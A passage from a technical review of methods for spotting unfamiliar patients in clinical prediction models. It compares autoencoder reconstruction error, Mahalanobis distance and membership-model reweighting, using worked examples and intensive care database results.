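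In the blood pressure example, V holds the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71). The patient at (6, 6) has c = 8.49, and the rebuilt record is also (6, 6), so the error is zero. If the development patients average 130/75 with standard deviations of 20 and 12, this patient's blood pressure is 250/147, which is a medical emergency. The patient at (2, 1), whose blood pressure is 170/87, has a higher error.

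A patient far from the development data can have a low error when any severity markers rise together. For example, if creatinine, urea and potassium rise together among the development patients, the autoencoder learns their usual proportions. A patient with far higher values of all three, in those proportions, can still have a low error.

Reconstruction error can miss a shift across a whole hospital. Suppose a hospital's patients have the same spread of blood pressures as the development patients, but both pressures are on average one standard deviation higher. The error depends only on the difference between the two pressures, so its distribution does not change, and 10% of the patients score above the threshold, as in the development data. A smaller total shift can have a larger effect if it goes against the usual relation between the two pressures. If systolic pressure were on average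 half a standard deviation higher and diastolic pressure half a standard deviation lower, almost half of the patients would score above the threshold.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ODBAE*, studied this problem in tables of physiological measurements. They distinguish influential points, which break the relation between features, from high leverage points, which follow it but lie far from the centre. Autoencoders easily detect influential points, such as a mouse whose length and weight are each ordinary but which is too light for its length. In simulated two-feature tables, however, an ordinary autoencoder detected high leverage points mainly in directions that it reconstructed poorly.

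### Why the error is not a probability density

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a record lies from the mean, taking correlations into account. In the example, its square is

D² = 2.5(x₁ − x₂)² + 0.28(x₁ + x₂)²

The reconstruction error is 0.25(x₁ − x₂)², which is a tenth of the first term and does not include the second. The table shows how this affects the results for the four patients, assuming blood pressures are normally distributed.

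| Patient | Error | Label (threshold 0.27) | Mahalanobis distance | Development patients at least as distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | ID-like | 1.1 | 57 in 100 |
| (2, 1) | 0.25 | ID-like | 2.2 | 8 in 100 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | OOD | 3.2 | 7 in 1,000 |
| (6, 6) | 0 | ID-like | 6.3 | 1 in 500 million |

Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, explain the difference by the constraints on each kind of model. A probability density must add up to 1 over all possible records, so a model that gives more probability to one region has to take it from another. An autoencoder has no such constraint. Its training rewards it for reconstructing the development patients accurately and does not penalise it for reconstructing everyone else accurately too. In the example, exp(−error) equals 1 along the entire infinite diagonal, so it could never add up to 1 as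 a density must. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) raises the related objection that the error alone does not define a geometrically coherent boundary between normal and abnormal records, which makes the scores hard to calibrate.

The error also depends on how the researchers scale the features. Patients at (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have an error of 0.25 and count as ID-like. If the researchers double the scale of systolic pressure and retrain, the leading direction tilts towards systolic pressure, and the 90th percentile of the errors rises to 0.42. The patient at (2, 1) now has an error of 0.23 and stays ID-like, but the patient at (1, 2) has an error of 0.54 and becomes OOD. The Mahalanobis distances stay the same because they adjust for the scale of each feature.

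Density is also an imperfect standard. Yoon and colleagues point out that when outliers are defined by a low but non-zero density, the choice of coordinates affects which points count as outliers. For example, replacing creatinine with its logarithm can change which patients look rare. Deep models that estimate densities can also fail badly. In Yoon and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the density model Glow had an average detection AUROC of 0.505, against 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder.

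### ReLU and sigmoid networks

Most autoencoders for patient records are non-linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But a ReLU unit is linear except that it outputs zero when its input sum is negative. Near the development data, different units switch on for different patients, which lets the network fit curves. Far enough out in any direction, the units stop switching on or off, and the network is a linear function from there on.

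Bouman and Heskes give a case where this reproduces the linear failure exactly. If all development patients lie on the diagonal, the simplest ReLU autoencoder learns the same weights as a linear one, plus a constant that keeps its unit active for every patient. It therefore also rebuilds (6, 6) perfectly. When the data are less tidy, the encoder and decoder may not match exactly beyond the edge of the development data, so the error can grow slowly with distance instead of staying at 0.

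They also trained small ReLU networks on simulated two-feature tables and mapped the areas where the average squared error was below 0.1. With 100 points from a normal distribution, one such area lay well outside the data, and the error there was lower than in much of the region the data occupied. Points scattered around a parabola gave even larger low-error areas outside the data, including with a deeper network of up to 100 units per layer.

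Sigmoid units level off at both ends. If all hidden units are sigmoids, the rebuilt values stay within fixed limits, so the error must eventually grow as the patient moves further from the development data. In the simulations, the sigmoid network fitted the single cloud of points well, and the good fit did not extend beyond the cloud. Engineers mostly avoid sigmoids in deep networks because they make training difficult. The intensive care autoencoders of Ulmer and colleagues and Zadorozhny and colleagues have only one hidden layer on each side of the code, so sigmoids would probably cause little difficulty in networks like these.

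### Patients between two groups

An autoencoder can also give low errors to patients who lie between groups of development patients. When Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders on two separate clusters, the ReLU network reconstructed points in an area between them well. The sigmoid network had a strip between the clusters where errors were lower than for many of the real points. Yoon and colleagues found the same with eight clusters.

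In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear autoencoder cannot avoid giving some distant patients low error. Its possible outputs form a plane, so if they include two groups of patients, they also include every combination of the two. Suppose one group has kidney disease and varies mainly in creatinine, while another has liver disease and varies mainly in bilirubin. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both groups well will also reconstruct a patient with extreme values of both, even if no development patient had both diseases.

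A non-linear autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the two groups without also learning to reconstruct their combinations. Yamaç and colleagues simulated two groups and tested how well reconstruction error identified records that lay in the groups' shared plane but belonged to neither. The AUROC was 1.000 with a ReLU autoencoder and 0.456 with a linear one, which had an average error of 0.14 for both familiar and unfamiliar records. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code did no better (AUROC 0.422) because it reconstructed all records poorly.

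But ordinary training doesn't make a network exclude the combinations, and detection can fail as a result. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) used a table about the size of a clinical one, with eight features for each of 47,000 simulated jets (sprays of particles). The collaboration trained an autoencoder on jets from top quarks, which are a mixture of several types, and tested it on jets from hypothetical dark matter processes. The detection AUROC was close to 0.5, and reducing the code from six numbers to five, four, three or two did not help.

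The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back towards 0.5 as the network became better at rebuilding the familiar jets. The physicists could see this fall only because they had also simulated the unfamiliar jets. This is a problem for a hospital, which usually has only the error on familiar patients to guide when it stops training.

### One abnormal value among many

Averaging over many features can also hide a value that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. If a value is 4 standard deviations from the mean and the autoencoder reconstructs it as the mean, it adds 16/p to the mean squared error, where p is the number of features. This is about 1.07 with the 15 features of the Dutch heart valve model and 0.027 with the 588 features used by Ulmer and colleagues.

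Ordinary variation in the error between patients also shrinks as the number of features grows, but more slowly than the effect of the abnormal value. If the squared differences average 0.3 in familiar patients, and the differences are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the error across patients is 0.11 with 15 features and 0.017 with 588. The abnormal value raises the error by almost 10 standard deviations with 15 features but by only about 1.6 with 588, which puts an otherwise average patient just past the 90th percentile of error. In real records the differences are correlated, so the ordinary variation shrinks less and the abnormal value probably stands out even less.

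Many small deviations can add more to the error than one large one. If a tenth of the 588 features are each off by one standard deviation, they add 0.1 to the error, almost four times as much as a single value that is off by 4 standard deviations. But a doctor may well be more concerned by one extreme potassium result than by 59 slightly unusual values.

### Do real patients fall in these regions?

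The proof shows that distant records with an error of 0 exist, but it doesn't show that hospitals admit such patients. Physiology limits how far a patient's measurements can move along the plane, and few people survive being 10 standard deviations from the mean on every severity marker. Real patients' measurements also seldom keep exactly to the usual proportions.

How much of a difference the error misses also depends on the direction of that difference. If a new hospital's patients differed from the development patients in a random direction, an average of d/p of the squared difference would lie within the plane, where a linear autoencoder misses it. That share is 20/56, or 36%, with the dimensions of the Amsterdam network, and 15/588, or about 3%, with those of Ulmer and colleagues. The true share is probably higher because hospitals don't differ at random. Their patients are often older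 or sicker, and age and severity affect many features at once, which is what makes a direction one of the leading ones.

A small code can stop an autoencoder from copying every input, but a distant patient can still have an error of 0. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) prove in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* that an autoencoder cannot copy every input if its code has fewer than half as many numbers as the layer before it. The blood pressure autoencoder, which compresses two numbers into one, cannot copy (1, −1) but rebuilds (6, 6) perfectly. Cai and colleagues also found that autoencoders with small codes rebuilt some abnormal regions of medical images.

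The size of the code still matters in practice. On one set of chest X-rays, cutting the code from 128 numbers to 4 raised the AUROC from 60.5% to 72.9%. On brain scans, the best size was 32, which gave an AUROC of 87.1%, compared with 70.8% for a code of 4. Cai and colleagues could identify the best size only because they had abnormal images to test on.

Despite these weaknesses, autoencoders do well in some comparisons. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) compared nine detectors on two non-clinical tables. The autoencoder had the highest AUROC on records of bank customers (0.731) and the second highest on network connections (0.993). However, *Investigating Mask-aware Prototype Learning for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that on complex, heterogeneous tables, reconstruction methods tend to give normal and abnormal rows similar errors. These results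 are compatible because an autoencoder's performance depends on whether the unfamiliar records break the relations it has learned.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to measure the distance between codes as well. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, use the score

α × D(z) + β × e(x)

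where D(z) is the Mahalanobis distance of the patient's code from the average code of the training records. To put the terms on a common scale, they divide each by its standard deviation in a validation set. In the blood pressure example, (6, 6) then scores 10.5, (1, −1) scores 7.1 and (1, 1) scores 1.7, which is the right order.

This repair takes almost no computation, since the hospital only has to store the mean and covariance of the codes. Denouden and colleagues tested it by training on one handwritten digit at a time and treating the other nine as unfamiliar. It raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.778 to 0.836 for the digit 8, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.802 for the digit 5. The method also assumes that the codes form a single cloud. If the development patients fall into two groups, a patient exactly halfway between them can have a distance of 0 and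 look more typical than anyone else.

Normalised autoencoders, which Yoon and colleagues proposed, deal with the missing budget directly. They define a density as

p(x) = exp(−e(x)/T) / Ω

where T is a constant and Ω is the total that makes the density add up to 1. Training lowers the error of the development records and raises the error of artificial records, which a sampling algorithm draws from regions where the error is currently low. If (6, 6) has a low error, the sampler should eventually reach it, and training will then raise its error. In a test where the unfamiliar images were a digit that the researchers had left out of training, the average AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.955. For the digit 1 it rose from 0.131, far worse than chance, to 0.919.

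This method is delicate to train because the sampler has to run at every step. In the particle physics data, the errors of both real and artificial records grew uncontrollably. Changing the loss function stopped this, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the network began to rebuild unfamiliar jets again. The CMS Collaboration solved the problem by training on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the artificial records to make their distribution match the real one. This made training stable and detection good, but training took up to ten times as long. Scoring a new record takes no longer than before.

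Computing time would hardly matter for a table with 15 features, but the number of patients might. The physicists used batches of 4,096 records to estimate the distance reliably, while the internal test set available for the Dutch autoencoder has fewer than 2,000.

A memory module limits what the decoder can receive. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learns a set of typical codes during training. It replaces each new record's code with a weighted average of the most similar stored codes, setting very small weights to zero. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the average can't lie beyond the outermost stored codes. If the outermost stored code in the blood pressure example corresponds to (2.5, 2.5), the error of the patient at (6, 6) is at least 12.25.

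On a table of network traffic with 120 columns, 50 stored codes raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true alarms with the share of anomalies found, from 0.934 to 0.964. In the video tests by Gong and colleagues, the codes added negligible computing time. However, the network also rebuilds familiar but uncommon records less well. In the medical image tests by Cai and colleagues, a memory module was slightly better than a plain autoencoder on two datasets and worse on the other two, with the AUROC falling from 82.6% to 63.9% on one set of brain scans. In a patient table, the records of people with rare diagnoses would be the most likely to be rebuilt poorly.

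Shen and colleagues change the loss function so that the rebuilt data lose the same amount of variance in every principal direction. The network no longer rebuilds the leading directions perfectly, so patients who are distant along those directions get higher errors. In simulations, the modified autoencoder detected high leverage points better than an ordinary one at every proportion of outliers tested. But they had defined the outliers as the records with the largest Mahalanobis distances, so computing that distance directly would have found all of them.

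More recent repairs train the network on altered records. Yamaç and colleagues add a disturbance to a development record, then train the network to output something close to the original and at least a certain distance from the disturbed version. They also train a second autoencoder on the codes from the first. On Arrhythmia, a public table of heart patients' records, the combination reached an F1 score of 70.8%, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier method. However, they used a validation set that included abnormal records to decide when to stop training. The method also protects only against the kinds of disturbance used in training, so the protection might not extend to a patient like (6, 6) if those disturbances were small.

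The same group repeated the test by Bouman and Heskes in which the digits 4, 5 and 7 are familiar and the others are not. The original autoencoder, with a code of two numbers, had an AUROC of 0.866. Increasing the code to nine numbers raised it to 0.893, and training on disturbed records raised it to 0.897. With the second autoencoder and two other changes, it reached 0.929. The larger code therefore accounted for over a third of the total gain.

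Niimi averages an unmodified autoencoder's ranking of the records with that of a Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns each record an energy related to its probability. This raised the AUROC by 0.014 on the bank customers and 0.002 on the network connections. The gains were statistically significant but small, and the method requires a second model that is harder to train.

### Searching for well-rebuilt outliers before use

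Whichever version a hospital chooses, Bouman and Heskes recommend looking for distant records with low errors before relying on it. The evaluator can pick a code, decode it into an artificial record, pass that record through the autoencoder again and compute the error. If the code has two numbers, the evaluator can easily repeat this over a grid of codes. With 15 numbers, even ten values for each would give 10¹⁵ combinations, so Bouman and Heskes suggest an optimisation method that changes the artificial record step by step to lower its error.

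On the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7, the grid search produced an image that resembled none of the three but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error among the training images was 8.47. With the digits 0 and 1, the search found a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with a minimum of 1.61 among the training images.

For patient records, the evaluator would also need to restrict the search to physiologically possible values and to records at least a set distance from every development patient. Clinicians should then review the results, because a low error outside the bulk of the data isn't always a mistake. One area that Bouman and Heskes found corresponded to a slanted 1, which is uncommon but normal.

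The evaluator has to search the exact network that the hospital will use, because in the digit experiments the problem appeared or disappeared depending on the random starting weights, and sometimes from one pass through the training data to the next. Even a search of the right network can miss distant patients with low error, so it is sensible to also compare each of the patient's values with its range in the development data. That check would flag the patient at (6, 6) but miss the one at (1, −1), whom the reconstruction error detects.

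## Comparison with classifiers trained to tell the two populations apart

Researchers train the autoencoder on development records alone, whereas an older method compares the development and validation datasets directly. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) pools the records and fits a membership model, here a logistic regression, to predict which dataset each patient comes from. It treats the populations as closely related if the model can barely separate them.

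### One number for two datasets

Debray and colleagues measure relatedness by the membership model's AUROC. Their example is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg) from eight yes/no predictors, such as recent surgery. They built it on primary care patients and tested it on three other samples.

| Sample | Patients | With thrombosis | AUROC of membership model | AUROC of diagnostic model |
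|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 |
| External 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| External 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| External 3, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Because the membership model could hardly distinguish external sample 1 from the development data, Debray and colleagues conclude that this sample mainly tested whether the diagnostic model's results could be reproduced in the same kind of patient. Samples 2 and 3 tested whether the diagnostic model transfers to different patients. It ranked those patients by risk more accurately than it ranked the development patients, because their predicted risks were more spread out. Similarity to the development data was also a poor guide to calibration. In sample 1, the most similar of the three, the actual odds of thrombosis were about 40% lower than predicted.

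*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to external validation, repeats the advice to quantify relatedness, which can also be done in other ways. In *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025) compared emergency patients in Palermo with five other Italian cohorts. Their measure, the degree of correspondence, is a p-value for the hypothesis that two datasets come from the same distribution. P-values depend on both sample size and the size of the difference, and these cohorts ranged from 75 to 2,114 patients, so two equally different cohorts could get very different results. A membership model's AUROC is less sensitive to sample size, although Debray and colleagues warn that such a model can overfit.

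A single number for a dataset does not identify which patients differ. An AUROC of 0.56 could arise because all the external patients differ slightly from the development patients, or because 12% of them are unlike anyone in the development data and the other 88% are indistinguishable from it (0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.56). The difference matters to a hospital deciding whose predictions to withhold.

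### From membership probabilities to weights

The membership model also gives each patient a probability of belonging to the development data. In *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, Debray divides this by the probability of belonging to the external data and weights the patient by the result. External patients who resemble the development patients then count more when evaluators measure the prediction model's performance.

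The weights work because they estimate a density ratio, which compares how common a record is in the two populations. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the relation from Bayes' rule. If π(x) is the probability that a patient with record x belongs to the development data, and the datasets contain n_dev and n_ext patients, then

p_dev(x) / p_ext(x) = (n_ext / n_dev) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

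With 8,000 development patients and 2,000 external ones, a patient with π(x) = 0.8 has a ratio of 0.25 × 4 = 1, so such patients are equally common in both populations. The factor n_ext/n_dev is the same for everyone, so it cancels when evaluators compute a weighted average.

Suppose 30% of development patients and 60% of external patients are over 80. The older external patients get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the younger ones 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If the Brier score is 0.04 in the older group and 0.02 in the younger, the external score is 0.032 before weighting and 0.026 after. If internal validation also gave 0.026, the difference in age would account for the whole gap between the internal score and the unweighted external score.

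Debray applied the weights to eight thrombosis models, each tested on 12 external datasets. Case mix explained most of the variation in AUROC between datasets for the simplest model, which used only one blood test, but not for models with two or more predictors.

Debray's membership model includes the outcome as well as the predictors, which is a problem for testing a prediction model. Perfect weights from such a membership model would make the external data match the development data in p(y|x) too, so every prediction model would appear to perform as well as it did in the development data. Weights from a logistic regression without interactions between the outcome and the predictors multiply every patient's odds of the outcome by the same factor, so they can hide a general fall in mortality but not a change in the effect of one predictor. Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoid the problem by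 computing weights from the predictors alone.

Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) also found evidence against including the outcome in the membership model. In a simulation reported in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, they weighted records from a related population to help build a model for a target population. When outcome risk differed between the populations, including the outcome gave worse results than leaving it out and recalibrating afterwards.

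### When too few patients overlap

Weights can't replace patients who are missing from the external data. In 2025, Elayan and colleagues tried to weight 98,716 heart attack patients over 75 to resemble patients of 75 or younger, and the weights added up to approximately zero. The weights also added up to approximately zero in the 2026 simulation when the mean of one predictor differed by four standard deviations.

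Smaller shifts also reduce the amount of usable data. In the blood pressure example, suppose both pressures are on average one standard deviation higher at the external hospital. With correct weights, 2,000 external patients would give about as much information as 660 unweighted ones. If systolic pressure were instead half a standard deviation higher and diastolic pressure half a standard deviation lower, they would give about as much as 160. At the Dutch valve patients' mortality of 3.3%, 160 patients would include about five deaths, too few to judge a mortality model.

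One remedy is to limit the weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) replaces the density ratio r with r / (αr + 1 − α), which can never exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, no patient has a weight above 10. This makes the weighted average more stable, but the weighted patients no longer match the development population exactly.

### Whether membership models are too linear

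Azizmalayeri and colleagues object to membership models for three reasons. The models are linear, they learn what separates two datasets rather than what the development data look like, and evaluators must refit them for each new hospital, which requires access to both datasets.

A linear model can miss a shift. Suppose two hospitals' patients have the same mean age, but the standard deviation is 10 years at the development hospital and 20 at the other. A logistic regression on age gives every patient the same probability, and its AUROC is 50%. If the evaluator adds age squared, the AUROC rises to 70%, because the very young and very old are more likely to come from the other hospital.

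Adding one term fixed the problem in that example without a change of method. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (2023) reports a simulation in which only membership models that allowed non-linear effects gave unbiased results, and only where the populations overlapped. This confirms the objection to plain logistic regression, but also shows that membership models need not be linear. Elayan and colleagues suggest adding higher-order terms and interactions, and *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates the density ratio with a deep neural network.

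In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) prove that logistic regression estimates the ratio well enough for reweighting when both populations belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes the normal distribution. For normal distributions, the regression needs terms for the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The 15 features of the Dutch model give at most 135 terms, which is manageable with 10,693 patients. The 588 intensive care features of Ulmer and colleagues give 173,754, so an evaluator would need another kind of classifier or far fewer features.

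### The two-dimensional simulation

Azizmalayeri and colleagues support their case with a simulation. They sampled development data with two features from a multivariate normal distribution and trained an autoencoder on them. They also fitted logistic regressions to separate the same data from other datasets with different means and covariances. They then used each method to score points across the plane and mapped the scores, with lighter colours for higher similarity.

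On the autoencoder's map, similarity fell smoothly with distance from the development data. The logistic regressions divided the plane with straight boundaries and sometimes gave points further from the data higher similarity than closer ones. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder, unlike logistic regression, captures the non-linear structure of the development data.

The design can't support the part about non-linear structure, because a normal distribution has none. Its contours are ellipses, and for two features it is fully described by their means, variances and covariance. The Mahalanobis distance uses these numbers and would produce the ideal map, but the simulation includes neither it nor a non-linear classifier. By Adil and Błasiok's result, adding the square of each feature and their product to the logistic regression would have been enough to estimate the density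 ratio correctly. The comparison is also purely visual, with no detection AUROC for either method.

Evaluators also cannot count on such a smooth map, because Bouman and Heskes found an area of low error outside similar data. The simulation does show that a plain logistic regression is a poor measure of distance from the development data.

### Familiar, or only more familiar than the alternative

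A membership model estimates whether a patient is more typical of the development population than of the external one. A patient who is extremely rare in both can therefore still get a high probability of belonging to the development population. Some of the odd scores far from the data are correct in this sense, so a better classifier would not remove them.

Suppose development patients have a mean age of 70, patients at an external hospital have a mean age of 80, and age is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 10. With equal numbers from each group, a perfect membership model gives a 30-year-old a 99% probability of belonging to the development data, because the patient is four standard deviations below the development mean but five below the external mean. That probability is correct for reweighting, but it is a badly misleading guide to whether to trust a prediction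 for a patient so far from the development mean.

The score also depends on which hospital supplies the comparison. In this example, a 90-year-old has an 18% probability of belonging to the development data. If the mean age at the external hospital were 60 instead of 80, the same patient's probability would be 92%, even with the same development data. If the two populations were identical, every patient, however unusual, would get 50%.

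Azizmalayeri and colleagues are therefore right that membership models don't measure resemblance to the development data as such, and their objection also applies to non-linear classifiers. It is a reason to use a score based on the development data alone, such as reconstruction error or the Mahalanobis distance, to identify unfamiliar patients.

### Weights from two autoencoders

For reweighting, the comparison between the two populations is exactly what evaluators need. Azizmalayeri and colleagues nevertheless recommend generative models such as autoencoders for this purpose too. Their weight for an external patient is

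w(x) = f_dev(x) / f_ext(x)

where f_dev(x) is the patient's similarity to the development data and f_ext(x) the similarity to the external data. With autoencoders, this means training a second network on the external patients.

After weighting, a record x is represented in proportion to p_ext(x) × w(x). To match the development population, this product must be proportional to p_dev(x), so w(x) must be proportional to p_dev(x)/p_ext(x). The formula gives such weights if each similarity score is proportional to the corresponding density. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on how well the similarity is estimated. However, Yoon and colleagues point out that a plain autoencoder does not estimate a density.

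Splitting patients into ID-like and OOD groups with a threshold requires only that the reconstruction error put them in the right order. The CMS Collaboration describes the ideal error as one that rises whenever the density of the training data falls, and such an error would order patients correctly. Weights require more than the order, because they also depend on how much more common one record is than another.

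The blood pressure example shows how wrong the weights can be. Both pressures are again one standard deviation higher on average at the external hospital, with the same spread and correlation. A linear autoencoder trained there learns the same diagonal as the one trained on the development data. The two networks therefore have the same error for each patient, (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so all the weights are 1 however the evaluator converts errors into similarities.

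| External patient | Correct weight | Weight from two autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.74 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.57 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.19 | 1 |

The weighting would change nothing, and an evaluator could blame the prediction model for a difference in case mix. Logistic regression would estimate the correct weights here, because the log ratio of two normal densities with equal covariances is linear.

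Even when the autoencoders detect the shift, the weights depend on how error is converted to similarity, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not specify a conversion. At the hospital where systolic pressure is half a standard deviation higher and diastolic pressure half a standard deviation lower, a patient at (0, 0) should have a weight of 3.49 and a patient at (1, 0) a weight of 0.29. With exp(−error) as the similarity, the weights are 1.28 and 0.78, so most of the difference in case mix remains. Multiplying the errors by 5 before taking the exponential would give exactly the right weights, but an evaluator could not determine that factor from the networks' output. With 1/error, the patient at (0, 0) would have an infinite weight.

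Normalised autoencoders, which Yoon and colleagues designed to define a density, could in principle provide the densities for the formula. Evaluators would still have to estimate two densities and divide one by the other, and *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds* (2024) describes such two-step methods as computationally unstable. A small error in the denominator can cause a large error in the ratio.

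Adil and Błasiok are less pessimistic. They prove that estimating the numerator and denominator separately can give accurate weighted averages if the true ratio rarely exceeds some limit and the evaluator discards records whose estimated ratio is above it. But the higher the limit, the more accurate the denominator has to be. In the Dutch study, the denominator covers a single hospital with 1,672 to 2,672 patients, while the numerator covers four hospitals together.

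A flexible membership model is therefore the safer source of weights. With any method, evaluators can check the weights by comparing the weighted means and spreads of the external patients' predictors with those of the development patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not report this check, which is a reason for caution about their reweighted results for the Dutch hospitals.

### Sharing a network instead of patient records

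An autoencoder avoids the practical problem of refitting a classifier for each hospital. The development team can train it once and send it to any number of hospitals, which then score their patients on the same scale. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that this eases privacy concerns about sharing development data.

Membership models don't need the development records either. Debray and colleagues point out that the means and covariances of the development variables are enough to estimate one, and that evaluators can borrow missing values from the external sample. They caution that summaries can mask subtle differences between the samples. For the 15 Dutch predictors and the outcome, the means and covariances come to 152 numbers, which would fit in an appendix. A hospital could also use the same numbers to compute each patient's Mahalanobis distance. A shared autoencoder can add information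 about relations that means and covariances don't capture, such as the curved one between creatinine and kidney function.

A trained network may also reveal information about the patients in its training data. Schreyer, Anderson and Thompson (2025), in *Generalization is not a universal guarantee*, combine reconstruction error with two other measures, including the distance from a new record's code to the nearest training codes. They warn that their method may expose private details of the training data, because users keep the encoder, the decoder and the codes of all training records. Anyone who has a patient's code and the decoder can rebuild an approximate copy of that patient's record.

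Reconstruction error alone doesn't require the codes, so a hospital should not send them. But in tests by Schreyer and colleagues, blurred photographs had lower reconstruction errors than the originals, and the distance between codes helped detect the blurred ones. The fix by Denouden and colleagues is a compromise because it requires only the mean and covariance of the codes.

Some risk remains even without the codes. Networks tend to have lower errors on their own training records, so someone who already has a person's data could infer from an unusually low error that the person was in the development data. For a registry of heart valve patients, this would reveal that the person had the operation. The risk is probably greatest when the training set is small and the network has overfitted. Azizmalayeri and colleagues do not measure this risk. Before releasing a network, the development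 team could compare its errors on training patients with its errors on held-out patients. If these clearly differ, the team could keep the network on its own server and return only scores, but other hospitals would then have to send in their patients' records.

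## Tests on intensive care records: which patient groups are detected

To test reconstruction error on intensive care records, researchers train an autoencoder without a chosen group of patients, which they treat as OOD. They then use the AUROC to measure how well the error detects that group. In three such studies, the error detected patients from another database almost every time, but it did little better than chance when the groups differed in age, sex or ethnicity.

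### How the researchers chose the groups

Ulmer and colleagues used eICU and MIMIC-III, a predecessor of MIMIC-IV with patients from one Boston hospital. They kept adults who stayed in intensive care for at least 48 hours, which left 38,072 stays in eICU and 21,139 in MIMIC-III. With help from medical professionals, they chose patient groups that might plausibly be missing from a model's training data but appear after its release. They defined these groups by demographics (such as newborns, women or black patients), type of admission (elective or emergency) or diagnosis (such as kidney failure or epilepsy). They removed each group in turn from the training data, trained the autoencoder and then scored the removed patients. They also trained on one database and scored the other, and they corrupted records by multiplying one feature at a time.

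Zadorozhny and colleagues chose their test groups according to the prediction model's intended use. The model estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, so doctors should use it only for patients who are about to leave. Anyone else in the unit is out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition, including patients who are still days from discharge, on a ventilator or on drugs that support the circulation. The Amsterdam database includes many such cases, because it has a row for each day a patient spent in the unit, with 58,142 rows from 15,753 patients. One trained autoencoder can score every group that is compared with the same familiar patients, because none of those groups was in its training data. The researchers also scored 130 patients with confirmed covid-19 and 140 with suspected covid-19.

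Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran the largest of the three comparisons, with 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV. They summarised each series of measurements with the same six statistics over the same seven stretches as Ulmer and colleagues. This gives 588 columns for the 14 repeatedly measured variables in eICU and 378 for the nine in MIMIC-IV, plus a few fixed facts such as age and sex. For the near-OOD tests, they split each database by one of these fixed facts. For the far-OOD tests between databases, they used only the variables that both record. The figures below are from the 2023 preprint, though a journal version appeared in 2025.

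### Results by type of group

The table gives the autoencoder's results in the studies by Azizmalayeri and colleagues and, for covid-19, Zadorozhny and colleagues. The last column shows the share of familiar patients who also score above the threshold when the researchers set it low enough to catch 95% of the OOD group.

| Difference | Familiar patients | OOD group | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
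| Database | MIMIC-IV | eICU | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Database | eICU | MIMIC-IV | 96.5% | 17.5% |
| One feature × 1,000 | eICU | Corrupted eICU records | 90.0% | 22.0% |
| One feature × 1,000 | MIMIC-IV | Corrupted MIMIC-IV records | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| First care unit | MIMIC-IV, heart unit | Other units | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| Disease | Amsterdam | Confirmed covid-19 | Above 70% | – |
| Admission | MIMIC-IV, same-day surgery | Other admissions | 63.1% | 94.0% |
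| Age | MIMIC-IV, over 70 | 70 or younger | 56.8% | 90.7% |
| Age | eICU, over 70 | 70 or younger | 50.0% | 94.3% |
| Ethnicity | eICU, Caucasian | Other patients | 55.1% | 93.3% |
| Ethnicity | eICU, African American | Other patients | 47.4% | 95.9% |
| Sex | eICU, women | Men | 51.0% | 95.0% |
| Sex | MIMIC-IV, women | Men | 50.2% | 94.4% |

A random score would have an AUROC of 50% and a false alarm rate of 95%. The results for sex are almost exactly the same as this, and those for age in eICU are no better. For the heart unit, detecting 95% of the patients from other units would mean flagging almost three quarters of the unit's own patients, even though the AUROC looks respectable.

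Ulmer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2020. Their autoencoder did well at detecting patients from a different database than the one it was trained on, and it detected a scaled feature more reliably the larger the scaling factor. But among the clinical groups, it clearly detected only newborns. It missed emergency admissions, for whom the mortality models also made worse predictions.

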